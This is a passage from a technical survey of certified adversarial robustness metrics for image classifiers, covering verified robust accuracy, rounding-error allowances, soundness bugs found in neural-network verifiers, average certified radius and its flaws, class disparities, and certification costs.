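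Murray therefore adds a separate allowance for rounding to the usual test, so that a certificate requires

margin > Lε + rounding error at x + largest rounding error in the ball.

The first error term is needed because the margin at x is computed in floating point, and the second because the network also processes any altered input in floating point. The new test rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

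The extra allowance lowers VRA on the unaltered networks. The last column uses a less pessimistic allowance, based on measurements made by running the network at higher precision before deployment.

| Data | VRA assuming exact arithmetic | VRA allowing for rounding | VRA with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

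The search refuted none of the original CIFAR-10 certificates, so the drop doesn't mean that more than half of them were false. The allowance covers the worst possible rounding error, which is usually much larger than the actual error. The allowance is especially large for CIFAR-10 because the inputs are large compared with the certified radius. A network of the same design for recognising handwritten characters lost only 0.83 points, from 75.37% to 74.54%.

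Neither certifier removes every source of error. Tobler and colleagues' program has a formal proof but assumes the network uses exact arithmetic. Murray's method allows for rounding and has a computer-checked proof, but the program that implements it has no such proof. Most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic, so their VRA figures, strictly speaking, describe an idealised version of the network.

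### Testing a certifier

An ERA below a comparable VRA proves an error, and all 15 cascades fail this test. But comparing totals can miss a serious error. Suppose a bug makes the certifier in the 1,000-point example certify 50 of the 90 points that an attack has broken. VRA rises from 60% to 65%, which is still below both the ERA of 69% and the true robust accuracy of 66%, so the totals don't reveal the 50 false certifications.

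It is therefore better to compare the results point by point. A single certified point with a confirmed adversarial example proves that a certifier is unsound, unless its certificates are only meant to hold with high probability.

Failing to find such a point is much weaker evidence, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points close to the edge of a ball, while using adversarial training to make the rest of the ball robust. They then discarded every planted example that strong attacks could find, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 test cases, each with a hidden counterexample. Accuracy on them is 100% under these attacks, but true robust accuracy is zero.

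Any certificate for one of these cases must be false, and three established verifiers issued such certificates. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small patches of an image with their averages. With its usual way of splitting the problem, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all ten cases on two of these networks. A 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 cases on three other networks.

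The first two verifiers had the same bug because they shared a software library. The library treated two settings of an average-pooling layer as always equal, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they weren't. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Before that, someone might have mistaken agreement between the two verifiers for independent confirmation.

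Cross-checking also missed an error in the 2023 verification competition. Marabou marked every case in one set as verified, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later learned that Marabou's result was unsound.

In 2025 the competition added a set of SoundnessBench problems that are all known to have counterexamples. A verifier that reports any of them as "verified" therefore probably has a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The networks are small and artificial, so a good result is only limited evidence of how a verifier behaves on larger ones.

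*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and solved 3,164 cases, while NeuralSAT gave 94 and solved 2,637. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955. Because these counts combine the two faults, they don't show how many false proofs each tool produced. They could also miss false proofs, because the correct answer is usually unknown unless another tool finds a counterexample.

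Even a counterexample can be disputed when rounding decides whether it works. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the problem's conditions by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if the organisers run the network themselves and find that the counterexample meets the original conditions exactly.

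Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to provide proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. Checking the proofs would expose mistakes like the average-pooling bug, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic could still be wrong about the network that actually runs.

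## What does one figure hide when two classifiers are compared?

VRA gives the share of test points that pass at one radius. Two classifiers can have equal VRA, measured with the same sound certifier on the same test set, and still differ in which points pass, how many would pass at another radius, and how often they are right on unaltered inputs.

### Curves that cross

Measuring VRA at every radius gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. The ranking of two classifiers depends on the choice of radius only when their curves cross.

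PixelDP, the noise-based method of Lecuyer and colleagues, provides an early example. They built several versions of a CIFAR-10 network, adding more noise to those meant to withstand larger attacks. The version built for attacks of size 0.03 had the highest VRA at ℓ2 radii up to 0.03, the version built for 0.1 had the highest between 0.03 and 0.14, and the version built for 0.3 had the highest beyond 0.14. More noise makes the averaged scores change more slowly as the input moves, which allows larger certified radii, but it also hides detail that the network needs.

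The same thing happens with current networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares a new design with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. All the networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and get their certificates from their margins. The table gives percentages for four of them, with radii in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Clean accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | VRA at 72/255 | VRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
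| CPL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

CPL and AOL have about the same VRA at 36/255, but AOL is 16 points ahead at 108/255. AOL also trails the larger LipNeXt network by 9.2 points at 36/255 but leads it by 5.7 at 108/255. If VRA falls steadily between the measured radii, those two curves cross at about 83/255. The larger LipNeXt network is ahead of the smaller one only at 36/255, so their curves cross too. Both LipNeXt networks are above CPL at all three radii.

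Training largely determines the radii at which a classifier's VRA is high. As Brau and colleagues explain, a common training loss subtracts an offset from the true class's score, so the true class has to outscore the others by at least that much. The offset is usually the margin needed for a certificate at the target radius. A second setting, the temperature, smooths the loss. Raising the temperature improves VRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe such losses as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget".

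A table of VRAs at several radii doesn't always show how one network's VRA changes with the radius. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1 because the radii are so far apart. Their best VRAs were 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1, but no single network achieved both. The network for the larger radius had a clean accuracy of 41.0%, 16 points below the other's.

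### Just short of the radius

The radius 36/255 is about 0.1412. A correctly classified point with a certified radius of 0.140 adds nothing to VRA at that radius, just like a misclassified point or one on the decision boundary. Correctly classified points with certified radii of 0.142 and 2 both count in full.

Some training methods make use of this cutoff. The hinge loss penalises a network only while a point's margin is too small for a certificate at the target radius. Logit annealing, another loss, gives less weight to points whose margins are already large, so that training can concentrate on the others. This makes sense if attackers can't go beyond ε, but the usual radii are chosen by convention, and a network trained this way could lose many of its certificates just beyond the reported radius.

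Randomized smoothing has a second cutoff, which depends on the number of noisy copies. If all N copies of an input get the same label, its certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where α is the permitted chance of a false certificate. No input can get a larger radius than this. With the usual 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, the ceiling is about 3.8σ.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares seven training methods on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.95. At a radius of 0.75, the seven VRAs ranged from 32.4% to 48.3%. At 1.0 they were all zero because of the noise level and the number of noisy copies, so the VRAs at that radius can't be used to compare the training methods.

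The ceiling is lower with fewer copies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used only 200 copies per input to certify language models that detect attacks in network traffic. In one test with σ = 0.25, VRA was at least 60% up to a radius of 0.30 and dropped sharply near the ceiling of about 0.46.

### Figures at different radii or in different norms

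Suppose network P has a VRA of 60% at 72/255 and network Q has 70% at 36/255. P's VRA at 36/255 is at least 60%, but it could be 65% or 90%, so we can't tell which network is better at either radius. We can rank them only if the network tested at the larger radius also has the higher figure. If P had 75% at 72/255, it would have at least 75% at 36/255, while Q would have at most 70% at 72/255. P would then be ahead at both radii and at every radius between them.

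A comparison supports even weaker conclusions when the two classifiers are certified in different norms, because neither of the usual CIFAR-10 balls contains the other. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.65/255, about a third of the usual 2/255. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers every ℓ2 change only up to 2/255, one eighteenth of the usual 36/255. A VRA at the standard radius in one norm therefore gives almost no information about VRA at the standard radius in the other.

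The ranking of two networks can also reverse between norms. Lecuyer and colleagues used photographs of house numbers to attack a PixelDP network and an earlier certified network trained for the ℓ∞ norm. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP kept an accuracy of about 55% and the earlier network less than 20%. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.03, PixelDP's accuracy was 22.8% and the earlier network's was 32.7%. These are accuracies under attack, not VRAs, but a ranking by VRA can also depend on the norm, because each network was trained for one norm.

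### Equal VRA, different clean accuracy

Two networks can have the same VRA at the same radius and in the same norm, yet differ widely in clean accuracy. The example below sorts the test points for two invented networks into the usual four groups.

Network A:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

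Network B:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Wrong | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Networks A and B both have a VRA of 60%. Network A is right on 80% of the unaltered inputs, and the certifier can prove three quarters of those correct predictions robust. Network B is right on only 64%, but the certifier can prove nearly all of its correct predictions robust. B also has more certified predictions overall, although 21% of them are wrong, compared with 3% for A.

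If the classifier has to answer every input and ε is the right radius, these figures give no reason to prefer B. The two guarantees are equal, and A gets 160 more unaltered inputs right. A's true robust accuracy might be as high as 80%, whereas B's cannot exceed 64%. B could still be better at a larger radius if its margins are wider.

Real networks have equal VRAs at any radius where their curves cross. The curves of the PixelDP networks built for attacks of 0.1 and 0.3 cross at a radius of 0.14, so a table of VRAs at that radius would show a tie, even though the networks' clean accuracies are 87.0% and 70.9%.

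When both figures differ, the choice depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers alter a randomly chosen share a of the inputs, by no more than ε. The guaranteed accuracy is then

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × VRA.

At a radius of 108/255, this formula gives 74.0% for CPL and 69.3% for AOL if attackers alter a tenth of the inputs. If they alter half, it gives 55.8% for CPL and 60.3% for AOL. The two results are equal when a is about 30%. The formula doesn't apply if attackers choose their targets, because they would pick inputs that the network classifies correctly but not robustly.

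### The area under the curve

Many papers on randomized smoothing avoid choosing a radius by reporting the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified points counted as zero:

ACR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ] × Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the certified radius at point i.

ACR is also the area under the VRA curve. A point with radius Rᵢ passes at every ε from 0 to Rᵢ, so Rᵢ is the length of the interval over which it passes:

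Rᵢ = ∫₀^∞ 1[Rᵢ ≥ ε] dε.

Putting this into the definition and averaging over the points before integrating gives

ACR = ∫₀^∞ VRA(ε) dε.

Suppose a test set has four points. Three are correct, with radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and one is wrong. The ACR is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The VRA is 75% up to 0.2, 50% from 0.2 to 0.5 and 25% from 0.5 to 0.8, so the area under its curve is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.075, which is also 0.375.

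Curves with very different shapes can have the same area under them. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks Sun and colleagues evaluated. Gaussian training, the basic method, adds random noise to the training images. CAT-RS is a more elaborate method from 2023, and the last row shows a method Sun and colleagues designed to raise ACR. The VRAs are percentages.

| Training and noise level | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
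|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.25 | 0.562 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The first two networks have the same ACR, but the second is at least 7 points better at every radius up to 0.75 and has no certificates at 1.0. The last network has the highest ACR in the table and the lowest clean accuracy.

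The area also affects figures at a single radius when researchers use it to choose their settings. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* picked a noise level for each method by maximising this area or minimising the average error. Some of the methods might therefore have a higher VRA at 0.15, the radius the paper highlights, with a different noise level.

### A constant classifier with a high ACR

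Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an ACR above any number you choose. Noise never changes its answer, so every input gets the largest certified radius that the number of copies allows. With K classes, the most common one makes up at least 1/K of the test set. A classifier that always predicts that class therefore has an ACR of at least

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) / K,

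which grows without limit as N increases.

The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of copies, however. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies of each image, it is about 0.38, compared with 0.534 for Gaussian training. Matching the 0.844 of Sun and colleagues' best network would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies. Raising σ is much easier, because the constant classifier loses no accuracy when the noise increases. At σ = 2.3, the usual 100,000 copies are enough to pass 0.844. Comparing ACRs at different noise levels is therefore riskier than the theorem alone might suggest.

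A simpler case shows how ACR and VRA differ. Half the images in a test set show cats and half show dogs. A constant classifier labels every image "cat". A second classifier labels every image correctly, and its base classifier labels each noisy copy correctly with probability 0.9. With unlimited sampling, the constant classifier has a VRA of 50% at every radius. The accurate classifier has a VRA of 100% up to σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28σ, and zero beyond that. Its ACR is 1.28σ, while the constant classifier's is infinite.

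With limited sampling, the ranking of classifiers by ACR can change more than once. Sun and colleagues calculated the ACRs in the next table for σ = 1 and α = 0.1%. The VRAs at radius 1 follow from the same assumptions.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant | ACR, accurate | VRA at 1, constant | VRA at 1, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 50% | 6% |
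| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 50% | 21% |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies, the lower one with 100, and the higher one again with 200 or more.

VRA at a fixed radius also depends on the number of copies. At radius 1, the accurate classifier is far behind with 200 copies, but its VRA rises to about 99% with 1,000. Certifying a point at this radius requires showing from the sample that the vote probability is at least 0.84. The true value is 0.9, which is close enough to 0.84 that a small sample is usually insufficient.

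Real networks lose certificates in the same way. One of Sun and colleagues' networks had a VRA of 36.5% at radius 0.5 with 100,000 copies. They estimated that 100 copies would give 31.6%, even with a looser α of 1%. The loss depends on how many points have vote probabilities just above the cutoff Φ(ε/σ), so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a general formula only for the average loss over all cutoffs, not for the loss at a particular radius.

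VRA avoids the main fault of ACR. Each point counts at most once, so the constant classifier can't score more than 50%, however many copies it uses and however large its radii are. But VRA can still favour the constant classifier at a badly chosen radius, such as 1.5σ, where the constant classifier scores 50% and the accurate one scores zero.

### Easy and hard inputs

ACR increases most when a network improves on inputs it already handles well. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising an input's vote probability from 0.99 to 0.999 extends its certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Sun and colleagues point out that raising another input's probability from 0 to 0.76 adds about as much. Any improvement that leaves the probability below one half adds nothing to ACR.

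Sun and colleagues found the same bias in networks trained with methods that had raised ACR. Compared with Gaussian training, these methods produced more images with a vote probability near 1 but also more with a probability near 0. These methods also gave easy images more influence on training, which the researchers assessed by measuring how strongly each image pushed the network's weights to change. The average push from an easy image was 0.45 times that from a hard one with Gaussian training, and 4.28 times with CAT-RS.

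To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to raise ACR, they changed Gaussian training in three ways. They discarded images with low vote probabilities partway through training, showed the network easy images more often, and replaced some of the random noise with noise that an attack had chosen to cause mistakes. At σ = 1, they discarded 42% of the training images, and the resulting network still had the highest ACR of the seven methods.

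The experiment's details are less damning than that result suggests. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images without the other two changes barely changed clean accuracy (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and improved VRA at every larger radius tested. The attack-based noise caused most of the harm, lowering clean accuracy to 76.7% when used alone. Discarding images substantially reduced clean accuracy only at σ = 1, from 51.5% to 46.8%.

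Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the progress in ACR reflects real gains by newer methods at large radii, but they object that papers presented a trade-off as a general improvement. They surveyed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with new or adapted networks. Seven of these based the claim on ACR without showing higher VRA at every radius.

Ranking by VRA at one radius still rewards neglecting hard inputs. Improving a point doesn't raise VRA if the network still can't certify it at ε, so a training method can raise VRA by neglecting the hardest points. But VRA rises only when more points are certified, whereas ACR can also rise when margins that are already sufficient get wider.

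### Unequal classes

A VRA of 60% on CIFAR-10 could mean 60% in each of the ten classes, or it could mean that no cat image has a certificate and the other nine classes each have a VRA of 66.7%.

Certified classifiers treat classes unequally. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) used randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 and measured errors for each class. Both clean and certified errors were high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships. Adversarially trained networks had the same weak classes, so smoothing can't be the only cause.

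*GF-Score* (Shah, 2026) splits a different certified robustness score into a score for each class, and reports the results for 22 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Cat was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. Models with better overall robustness tended to have larger differences between classes, so choosing the model with the highest average could widen those differences.

Smoothing adds its own bias. Suppose a network with a one-dimensional input labels values between −1 and 1 "cat" and all others "dog". After smoothing with σ = 1, the majority vote is "cat" only between about −0.93 and 0.93. At σ = 1.3, that range shrinks to about −0.67 to 0.67. At σ = 1.5, more than half of the noisy copies land outside the original range even when the input is zero, so the smoothed classifier never outputs "cat".

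Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that bounded decision regions shrink this way in higher dimensions too. With more dimensions, it takes less noise to make a region vanish. A round region of radius r in d dimensions vanishes when σ is only about r/√d, because the noise in each coordinate adds to the total distance.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments show how this can affect individual classes. They trained each network with the same amount of noise they used for smoothing.

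| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | ACR | Mean radius, correct points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, ACR barely changes while clean accuracy in the worst class falls by half, to 20.8%. VRA can't exceed clean accuracy, so at σ = 1.0 the worst class can't have a VRA above 20.8% at any radius.

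The last column keeps rising because it leaves out incorrect predictions. At σ = 3.0, only about 18% of the predictions were correct (0.32 / 1.80). A paper that reported only the mean radius of correct predictions would make this network look like the best of the four.

When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, it assigned nearly every input to the same class, so eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy and one had 98%. Training with noise reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

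### Individual points

Two classifiers can have the same VRA, overall and in every class, but protect different inputs. If each has 600 certified and correct points out of 1,000, they could have anywhere from 200 to 600 of those points in common. Replacing one classifier with the other could therefore remove the guarantee from as many as 400 inputs and extend it to 400 others.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, argue that such differences matter because an attacker may target a particular input rather than the average one. Some inputs also carry more risk. A system that reads road signs may need a guarantee for stop signs far more than for parking signs, but VRA counts both equally.

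Cullen and colleagues apply the same argument to methods for computing certificates. A higher average can give the impression that a new method improves every certificate, when it may enlarge some and shrink others. For smoothed classifiers, many certificates depend only on σ and the probabilities of the two most likely classes, so they could compare the formulas for every possible pair of probabilities without choosing a network or a dataset.

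The usual formula from Cohen and colleagues gave the larger radius when the probabilities of the top two classes added up to nearly 1. An older formula gave the larger radius when other classes also had a substantial share of the votes, which is likely when many classes resemble one another. Both formulas apply to the same smoothed classifier, so it is safe to take the larger radius for each input. Cullen and colleagues did this with both formulas and a new one of their own, which let them certify 9% more samples at σ = 1.

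## Can figures from different certification methods be compared?

VRA measures a classifier and a certifier together. Two papers can use the same test images, norm and radius and still report different figures for equally robust networks, because one certifier can prove robustness on more of the images than the other.

### The certifier's part in the figure

A small change to a certifier can greatly change the share of images it verifies. Maleki and Adibi ran two verifiers on MNIST networks. The slower one searches for the worst possible output, subject to constraints that describe how a ReLU behaves. They also tried a version without some of those constraints, which is still sound because removing constraints can only make the worst case look worse. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, this version certified none of the test images. Restoring only the constraint that a ReLU's output is never negative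 raised the verified share to 84%. Restoring the rest certified no more images but increased the time per image from 144 to 318 minutes.

VRA also depends on the solver's time limit. In the example with 1,000 test points, 60 points are correct and robust but have no certificate. Suppose a complete solver needs up to a minute each to prove 25 of them robust, up to an hour each for another 20, and up to a week each for the last 15. The same network then has a VRA of 62.5% with a one-minute limit, 64.5% with a one-hour limit and 66% with a one-week limit. A faster computer has the same effect as a longer limit, so a limit in seconds means little unless the paper also names the hardware.

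### Several verifiers on one network

If several sound verifiers examine the same network, one proof is enough for an input to count. With Sᵢ as the set of inputs that verifier i certifies, the combined share of n inputs is

|S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … | / n,

which is never lower than the best single verifier's share. This kind of cascade avoids the flaw in cascades of different classifiers, but it does inherit every false certificate from any verifier that has a bug.

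The order of the verifiers affects only the computing time. Maleki and Adibi ran their quick linear-programming verifier first and the slow semidefinite one on the remaining images. They tested two networks of the same design. Grad-NN was trained with a penalty derived from semidefinite programming, and LP-NN with bounds from linear programming. The table gives the percentage of images verified. The last column gives the percentage on which a PGD attack failed, which is an upper limit on the robust share.

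| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Quick verifier | Slow verifier | Both | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Grad-NN | 42 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
| | LP-NN | 82 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.2 | Grad-NN | 14 | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| | LP-NN | 78 | 66 | 82 | 84 |

At a radius of 0.1, the slow verifier took an average of 329 minutes per image. For Grad-NN, the quick verifier left 58% of the images to the slow one, so the average fell to 0.58 × 329, or about 191 minutes. For LP-NN, it left 18%, and the average fell to 59 minutes. A refined version applies the slow verifier's constraints in stages and skips those that help little. It cut the averages to 111 minutes for Grad-NN and 35 for LP-NN without losing any certificates.

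Adding constraints in stages can also waste time. For Grad-NN at a radius of 0.25, a version that used every stage took 177 minutes per image, compared with 156 for the slow verifier alone. This is probably because most images went through all the stages and were still not certified.

The largest gain in certificates, from 22% to 36%, came with the same network and radius. The quick verifier alone had certified 14%. Since 14% and 22% add up to 36%, the two methods certified no image in common. The slow method should normally prove more than the quick one, which suggests that its solver failed on every image that the quick verifier certified. With a more reliable solver, the cascade might have added much less.

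The results for LP-NN need some caution. The slow verifier's shares are the same for both networks at all four radii tested, and so are its running times, to the hundredth of a minute. This would be very unlikely if Maleki and Adibi had measured the two networks separately. All the percentages are also even, as they would be in a test on 50 images.

### Training for one certifier

Certified training favours networks on which the certifier's bounds are tight. A bound can be loose for one network and exact for another that computes the same function. Suppose a network has two linear layers, where the first triples horizontal distances and divides vertical ones by three, and the second does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 3, so a certifier that multiplies the constants gets 9, and it certifies a radius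 of 0.1 where the true constant would give 0.9. If each layer instead left its input unchanged, the same certifier would get the exact constant of 1.

Two layers that each leave the input unchanged compute the same function, and the certifier reports the full 0.9 for them. Training that penalises the product of the constants pushes a network towards this second form. A verifier that analysed both layers together would not give either form an advantage.

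LipNeXt, the design by Hu and colleagues, was built to have this fit. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they never stretch or shrink a vector, and multiplying the layers' constants therefore loses very little. Ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, usually do change distances. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with edges that wrap around preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts.

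Judging a network with a certifier it was not trained for can produce a false ranking. At a radius of 0.1, LP-NN scores 40 points higher than Grad-NN when only the quick verifier is used. But the slow verifier proved 88% of the images robust for Grad-NN, and the attack shows that LP-NN can't exceed 88%. Grad-NN is therefore at least as robust on these images.

The slow verifier can also mislead. At a radius of 0.2, it gives both networks 66%. But LP-NN is more robust, because the quick verifier proved that its robust accuracy is at least 78%, while the attack showed that Grad-NN's is at most 72%. Neither conclusion uses the doubtful figures for the slow verifier on LP-NN.

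A high figure from another method's certifier is as valid as any other because each certificate is still a proof, but a low figure may only mean that the certifier suits the network badly. The fairest comparison uses the best sound certifier available for each network, preferably several, and also reports accuracy under attack to show how many inputs have been neither certified nor successfully attacked.

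### Certificates for a majority vote

Randomized smoothing needs no special fit between the network and the certifier, because it certifies a new classifier made from the network's votes on noisy copies. Brau and colleagues show that its certificate is a version of the margin argument for Lipschitz networks. Let p_A be the probability that the base network gives the leading class on a noisy copy of the input, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. However irregular the base network is, Φ⁻¹ of each probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between the two can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the certified radius:

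(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the runner-up's probability p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the simpler formula used earlier. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the simpler formula gives 0.64. If p_B is known to be 0.05, the first formula gives 0.73.

A flat decision boundary shows where Φ⁻¹ comes from. If the base network's boundary is a plane at distance r from the input, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ). This probability is p_A, so r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula gives the exact distance. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other base network with the same p_A gives a vote that changes closer to the input.

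Their certification procedure estimates p_A in four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify a large number of fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p_A that is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. Abstain if the limit is one half or less. Otherwise, return the candidate class with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(lower limit).

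The second sample has to be fresh because a class may lead in the first sample partly by chance. The next table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1% if the classifier assigns exactly 90% of the copies to the candidate class.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

At ε = 0.5, the input would count towards VRA with 10,000 copies but not with 100. The number of copies therefore affects VRA much as a solver's time limit does.

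Because the certificate applies only to the vote, getting the guarantee in practice requires running the vote for every prediction. The certificate also assumes an ideal vote with unlimited copies, but a real program takes a sample and abstains if the lead isn't statistically significant. Suppose p_A is 0.9 and an attacker moves the input by 0.6, which is inside the exact radius of 0.64. In the worst case, the winning class's probability drops to about 0.53. The program would usually abstain with 1,000 copies, but would almost always give the original answer with 10,000. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the program from answering even at a certified input.

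The theorem places no conditions on the base classifier, so the classifier can include a program that removes the noise first. Many recent systems use a diffusion model for this, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) both build their base classifiers this way. The certificate then covers the whole chain of adding noise, removing it, classifying the result and taking a vote. Removing the noise first makes it possible to use a strong classifier that was never trained on noisy images.

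The cleaned-up images still differ from real ones because the diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly. Hedayatnia and colleagues looked for noise whose removal left an image that misled the classifier, and trained the classifier on those images. This raised VRA on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1 to 46.6%, from 42.8% when training with randomly chosen noise.

### What a failure rate of 0.1% does to VRA

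With α = 0.1%, a test on 500 images produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average. Because the noise for each image is independent, the chance of more than three false certificates, or 0.6 percentage points, is below 0.2%. With 10,000 images, the average is at most 10, and the chance of more than 20, or 0.2 points, is also below 0.2%.

A smoothed VRA of 60% on 500 images therefore means that, with very high probability, at least 59.4% of those images are correctly classified and robust under the ideal vote. The actual number of false certificates is probably even smaller, because a certificate is false only if the estimate of p_A is too high and the prediction also changes within ε. The uncertainty from testing only 500 images is several times larger than the correction for false certificates.

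The difference between probabilistic and deterministic guarantees therefore hardly matters for comparing VRAs, but it matters more to someone relying on a single certificate. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. An attacker who can resubmit the same input with new noise gets another chance of a false certificate on each attempt.

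The number of copies needed for a given precision grows only logarithmically as the failure rate α falls. By Hoeffding's inequality, this number is proportional to ln(1/α), so going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number of copies. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* incorrectly states that the growth is exponential.

Deterministic certificates have no stated failure rate, but they depend on correct code and on how the computer rounds numbers. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process.

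### What certification costs

In 2021, GloRo's developers timed four methods on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10:

| Method | Whole test set | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 0.4 seconds | 0.04 milliseconds |
| BCP | 5.8 seconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| KW | 2,515.6 seconds (42 minutes) | 0.25 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 36,845.5 seconds (10 hours) | 3.7 seconds |

Smoothing took about 90,000 times as long as GloRo but had a higher VRA, 64.2% against 58.4%. These timings are out of date, and the KW timing was measured on a different graphics card.

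Certification times in newer work vary even more widely. Once its Lipschitz constant is known, a Lipschitz network needs one ordinary run to certify an image. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, or about a millisecond each. The slow verifier in Maleki and Adibi's tests took 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor, for a network with only one hidden layer of 500 units. At that rate, it would need more than six years for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

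Smoothing takes so much computation that researchers have often tested it on only about 1% of the ImageNet validation set. With 100,000 copies per image, 500 images require 50 million runs of the network, and the full set would require 5 billion. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies and only 100 ImageNet images, which still required about a million runs of a denoiser with 552 million parameters, each followed by a run of a classifier with 87 million.

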